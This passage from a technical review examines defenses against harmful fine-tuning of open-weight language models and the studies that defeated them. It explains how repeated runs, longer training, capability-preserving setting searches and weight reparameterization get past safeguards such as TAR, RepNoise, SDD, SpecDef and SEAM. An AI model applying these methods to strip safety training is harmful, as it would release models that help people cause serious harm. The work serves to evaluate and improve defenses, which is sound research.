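The main objection to using forgetting as a defense is that attackers can use openly published methods designed to prevent it. These methods come from continual learning, a research field devoted to this problem, and include replay, penalties on changing important weights, and ways of choosing which weights to train. An attacker faces the same problem as a company that wants to teach a model medicine without ruining its math.

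The attacker also needs only one method that works, while the developer has to rule out all of them before release. The developer can't solve this by training the defense for longer because, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, the attacker decides how long to train after getting the finished weights.

Methods against forgetting can find a compromise between the old skill and the new one only if one exists, so the objection isn't decisive. In the two-weight network with an old loss of 5(a + b)², no method could keep the old skill and fully learn the new one. If a developer built the same kind of conflict between harmful skills and general capability, continual learning wouldn't let an attacker keep the capability and fully learn the harm. It takes experiments to find out whether an existing defense creates such a conflict. In SEAM's test with mixed harmful and benign data, which resembles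 replay, the attacker kept the capability but didn't get the harmful behavior, so the forgetting was avoidable there and something else stopped the attack.

### A saved copy of the weights

An attacker can also accept the occasional collapse and start again. The downloaded file survives whatever happens to a copy of it, so a failed attempt costs only that attempt. If one training run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker can expect to pay

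$$\text{expected cost}=\frac{c}{p}$$

At $20 a run, an attacker would spend about $100 on average to get past a defense that fails one time in five, and $20,000 if it fails one time in a thousand. Raising the expected cost to $1 million would require a defense that fails only once in 50,000 runs.

A developer would struggle to confirm that attacks rarely succeed. If 100 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate an attacker would expect to pay less than $700 for a successful attack. If testing is the only evidence that the defense works, the developer has to spend more on testing than the attacker would spend on attacking.

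The formula assumes that runs are independent and that each has the same probability of success, p. Real attacks don't fit this assumption because attackers learn from their failures, so their odds should improve with each run. But if a defense makes every run within the attacker's budget fail, then p is zero and repeating the attack doesn't help.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that repeating an attack could be enough to defeat two well-known defenses, RepNoise and TAR. They ran the original teams' own attacks five times each on the defended models those teams had released, changing only how the training data was shuffled. The original code had turned shuffling off, so every run gave the same result.

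The TAR model started at about 25% on questions about dangerous biology, the score expected from guessing. Its developers had reported that two of these three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the score of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With RepNoise, at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defense. The published results were within the range of the repeats, so the original teams had measured correctly, but they had measured only one run of each attack, and an attacker can do many runs and keep the best result.

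Averages can mislead in the same way, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. TAR's headline accuracy of 35.2% after an attack was a mean over many attacks, most of them the same kind of fine-tuning with different settings.

Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR had failed. In the first few training steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss jumped, probably because the weights had moved too far. Steadier training avoided the jump and largely restored the dangerous knowledge every time, so part of TAR's protection worked only against careless training.

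RepNoise and TAR are both blocking methods, so these results are not direct evidence about collapse. However, both models regained much of their supposedly removed ability after training on data with no harmful content. A trap that reacts only to harmful data would miss such an attack, and making it react to harmless data as well would stop it from being selective.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested the simplest change an attacker could make, which is to keep training. They applied six defenses to four models and fine-tuned each resulting model on 9,000 harmful examples for three full passes, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Two of the defenses, CTRAP and SDD, aim to make the model collapse, and the other four aim to block harmful learning. A judge model scored the answers to 1,000 unseen requests from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone with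 harmful aims.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. An increase does not always mean that a defense failed, since the smallest was only 0.022 and a defense that allows so little has arguably worked. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are stronger evidence of failure. CTRAP and SDD made practically no difference to how harmful that model became after three passes at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

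Capability varied much more. The table gives four runs at the highest learning rate, with capability measured as the share of correct answers on 600 multiple-choice questions. Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing when its internal activations are disturbed. VAA, the method from *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, does something similar with disturbed weights and focuses on the safety examples the model handles worst.

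| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release / at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 / 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 / 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 / 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 / 0.378 |

With CTRAP, harmful fine-tuning reduced Zephyr's capability, as intended, but only by about 13%. The attacker still got a very harmful model that answered half the questions. This attacker took no steps to protect capability, so a more careful one might have lost less. With Vaccine, the attacked model was more capable than the released one, perhaps because the fine-tuning undid some of the damage from the defense.

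The run that looks most like self-destruction used VAA, a blocking method, on Qwen3-8B. Capability fell almost to the level of guessing, and harmfulness dropped back from a peak of 0.363. VAA also withstood the attack on Zephyr at every learning rate, the clearest success for any defense in the study. However, the defense itself had lowered Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack.

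Each result comes from a single run, and VAA might have failed after more than three passes. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb from earlier security research that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. By that standard, a defense that only delays harmful learning by a few hundred steps achieves little.

### Searching for harm without damage

Unlike the two studies above, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) had the attacker search for training settings that would produce harm and preserve capability. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against nine kinds of tampering. For each kind, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

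Every model failed, each with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on larger models gave similar results, with 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

The result without the limit on MMLU-Pro matters more for self-destruction. When the search maximized only harmfulness under full fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Harmful training can therefore cause substantial forgetting even in an ordinary model with no trap, but an attacker who monitors capability can avoid most of it. A defense has to remove the training settings that avoid this forgetting, which is much harder than adding more settings that ruin the model.

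SDD apparently doesn't prevent attacks that make a model harmful while preserving its capability. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to three models, using the default settings from the original papers, and searched for such attacks. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness of SDD models under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score. In SDD's own paper, harmful fine-tuning had reduced capability almost to the level of guessing, but those experiments didn't search for an attack that would preserve it. The later result makes it likely that the earlier collapse was avoidable, but doesn't prove it, because the models were different.

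TAR did slightly better. The version its developers released lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and harmfulness after an attack still averaged at least 0.70. In these cases, everyone who downloads the model gets a weak one, including the attacker.

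The test did not include SEAM, CTRAP or TokenBuncher, and SDD might do better with tuned settings. MMLU-Pro is also multiple-choice, and fine-tuning can damage a model's writing or its other languages without lowering its score. Hossain and colleagues report that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests usually did too. That doesn't show how often the other scores fell when MMLU-Pro scores did not, so some of the successful attacks may have damaged the model more than the limit suggests.

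Kuo and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) both found that safeguards, including self-destructing ones, can also fail without any training, in which case self-destruction is never triggered.

### What repeated attempts cost

A defender can reply that searching still takes time, data and skill, and that many would-be attackers are short of all three. TamperBench offers some support for this, because Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a blocking defense called Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but harmfulness on the base version of Llama-3-8B was still 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, none of the tuned defenses kept harmfulness below 0.82.

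Defenses can stop people who barely try, or who remove a safeguard by accident. Qi and colleagues similarly concede that RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases.

The added cost to an attacker is small so far. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that in independent tests the best defenses have held for only several hundred training steps. Even a few thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Searching over 40 settings multiplies that cost, which also grows with the size of the model. A leading model with a trillion parameters would therefore cost much more to attack than the 8-billion-parameter models in most of these experiments.

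Data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, though Casper and colleagues consider this unclear. The answer probably depends on the harm. Anyone can download a dataset of harmful questions and answers that is good enough to remove a model's refusals. Good training data for a rare and dangerous laboratory skill is much harder to find, and an attacker who already has such data may not need the model.

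The skill needed to defeat a self-destructing model is a weak barrier if one skilled person can do it and publish the result, because nobody else then has to repeat the work. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. The defense therefore has to deter the most capable person willing to share, rather than the typical attacker. It works better against someone who wants to teach the model a secret skill and has reasons to keep the result private.

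### Whether a developer can guarantee a cost

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so the buyer knows what to expect even though someone may be able to open it. A developer might hope for a similar guarantee, such as a proof that harmful fine-tuning will take at least a certain number of steps.

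SpecDef comes with something close to this. Rosati and colleagues prove that it slows ordinary training by making the loss very steep, as long as nobody tries to undo it. They then prove how little this is worth against someone who does. Under standard assumptions, any method that can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs unchanged has to act through the weight matrices. Let M be the largest factor by which any of these matrices stretches its input. An attacker with enough knowledge can bring it down to

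$$M^{1/k}$$

by accepting a model with about k times as many layers. If the developer raises M to a million, a model three times as deep brings it back to 100, and one six times as deep brings it back to 10.

The developer can make M as large as they like, but the computation an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M. In tests on a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker needed a model about 4 times larger to undo SpecDef when the developer had multiplied the stretch by 100,000, 6 times larger at 1 million, and 10 times larger at 10 million. At 10 million, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

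Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but can't provide security against well-resourced ones. They suggest looking for methods that don't rely on slowing training down. A trap that ties harmful learning to a loss of capability might be one, since the attacker would lose capability however fast they trained. The proof doesn't cover such traps.

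### The same model with different gradients

A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a gradient trap would be hard to guarantee too. It starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights can produce exactly the same model. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v. It gives the same answers with u = 1 and v = 4 as with u = 2 and v = 2, because only the product matters. But the gradients differ, and one small training step changes the product in proportion to u² + v², which is 17 for the first version and 8 for the second. The first version therefore learns about twice as fast, and no test of the two versions' answers could reveal the difference.

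In general, suppose that multiplying the weights by a matrix A never changes what the model computes. Ordinary gradient descent on the new version then has the same effect as this update on the old one:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,P\,\nabla L(\theta),\qquad P=A^{-1}A^{-\top}$$

P scales the gradient more in some directions than in others. If A halves one group of weights and doubles another, P multiplies the first group's part of the gradient by 4 and the second group's by 1/4.

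A guarantee therefore has to hold for the fastest-learning equivalent version of the model, if the attacker can switch to it. Rosati and colleagues apply this to defenses that remove dangerous information, such as *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After 293 training steps on biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% of them correctly, compared with 68.9% for an unfiltered model and 69.3% for an equivalent version of the filtered model.

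Rosati and colleagues seem to go too far in taking this to mean that the filtered model's resistance may be little more than a side effect of how its weights are scaled. On questions outside the training set, the equivalent version scored 54.0%, well above the original filtered model's 45.3% but still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. With three runs each, that remaining 6-point gap is uncertain, but filtering may well have helped. In a much smaller model that had unlearned a task, switching to an equivalent version cut the time to relearn it from 280 steps to 25, in a single comparison.

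The paper is about removing information, not about gradient traps, so what it means for a method like SEAM is an inference. SEAM relies on the angle between two gradients, and that angle also depends on how the weights are scaled. Take the earlier example, with a harmful gradient of (1, −2) and a benign gradient of (1, 1), and think of each number as belonging to one weight in a much larger network. Their ordinary product is −1, so harmful training raises the benign loss. In the equivalent version with weights of 4 and 1/4, the product is positive:

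$$4\cdot(1\cdot 1)+\tfrac14\cdot(-2\cdot 1)=3.5$$

The two models give the same answers to every question, but only the first contains a trap. An attack step of size 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 in both models, but it raises the benign loss by about 0.1 in the first and lowers it by about 0.35 in the second. The cosine is −0.32 in the first and 0.76 in the second.

The trap is harder to cancel when the gradients are closer to opposite. If the cosine between them is c, the product can turn positive only when the most heavily weighted direction counts more than (1 − c)/(1 + c) times as much as the least heavily weighted one. That ratio is about 1.9 in the example, 19 at a cosine of −0.9 and 199 at −0.99. If the gradients are exactly opposite, no weighting of this kind can make the product positive. A developer who wants a robust trap therefore has good reason to push the cosine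 as close to −1 as possible, even if a milder conflict seems to be enough in tests.

The example has other limits as evidence about SEAM. In a real network, an attacker can use only the reweightings that leave the network's calculations unchanged, and these may not include one that cancels the trap. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, and the angle can change as soon as the weights move. A guarantee would have to limit what an attacker can gain from every equivalent version of the model they can reach, along every training path within their resources. The papers on SEAM, CTRAP, SDD and TokenBuncher don't prove such a limit.
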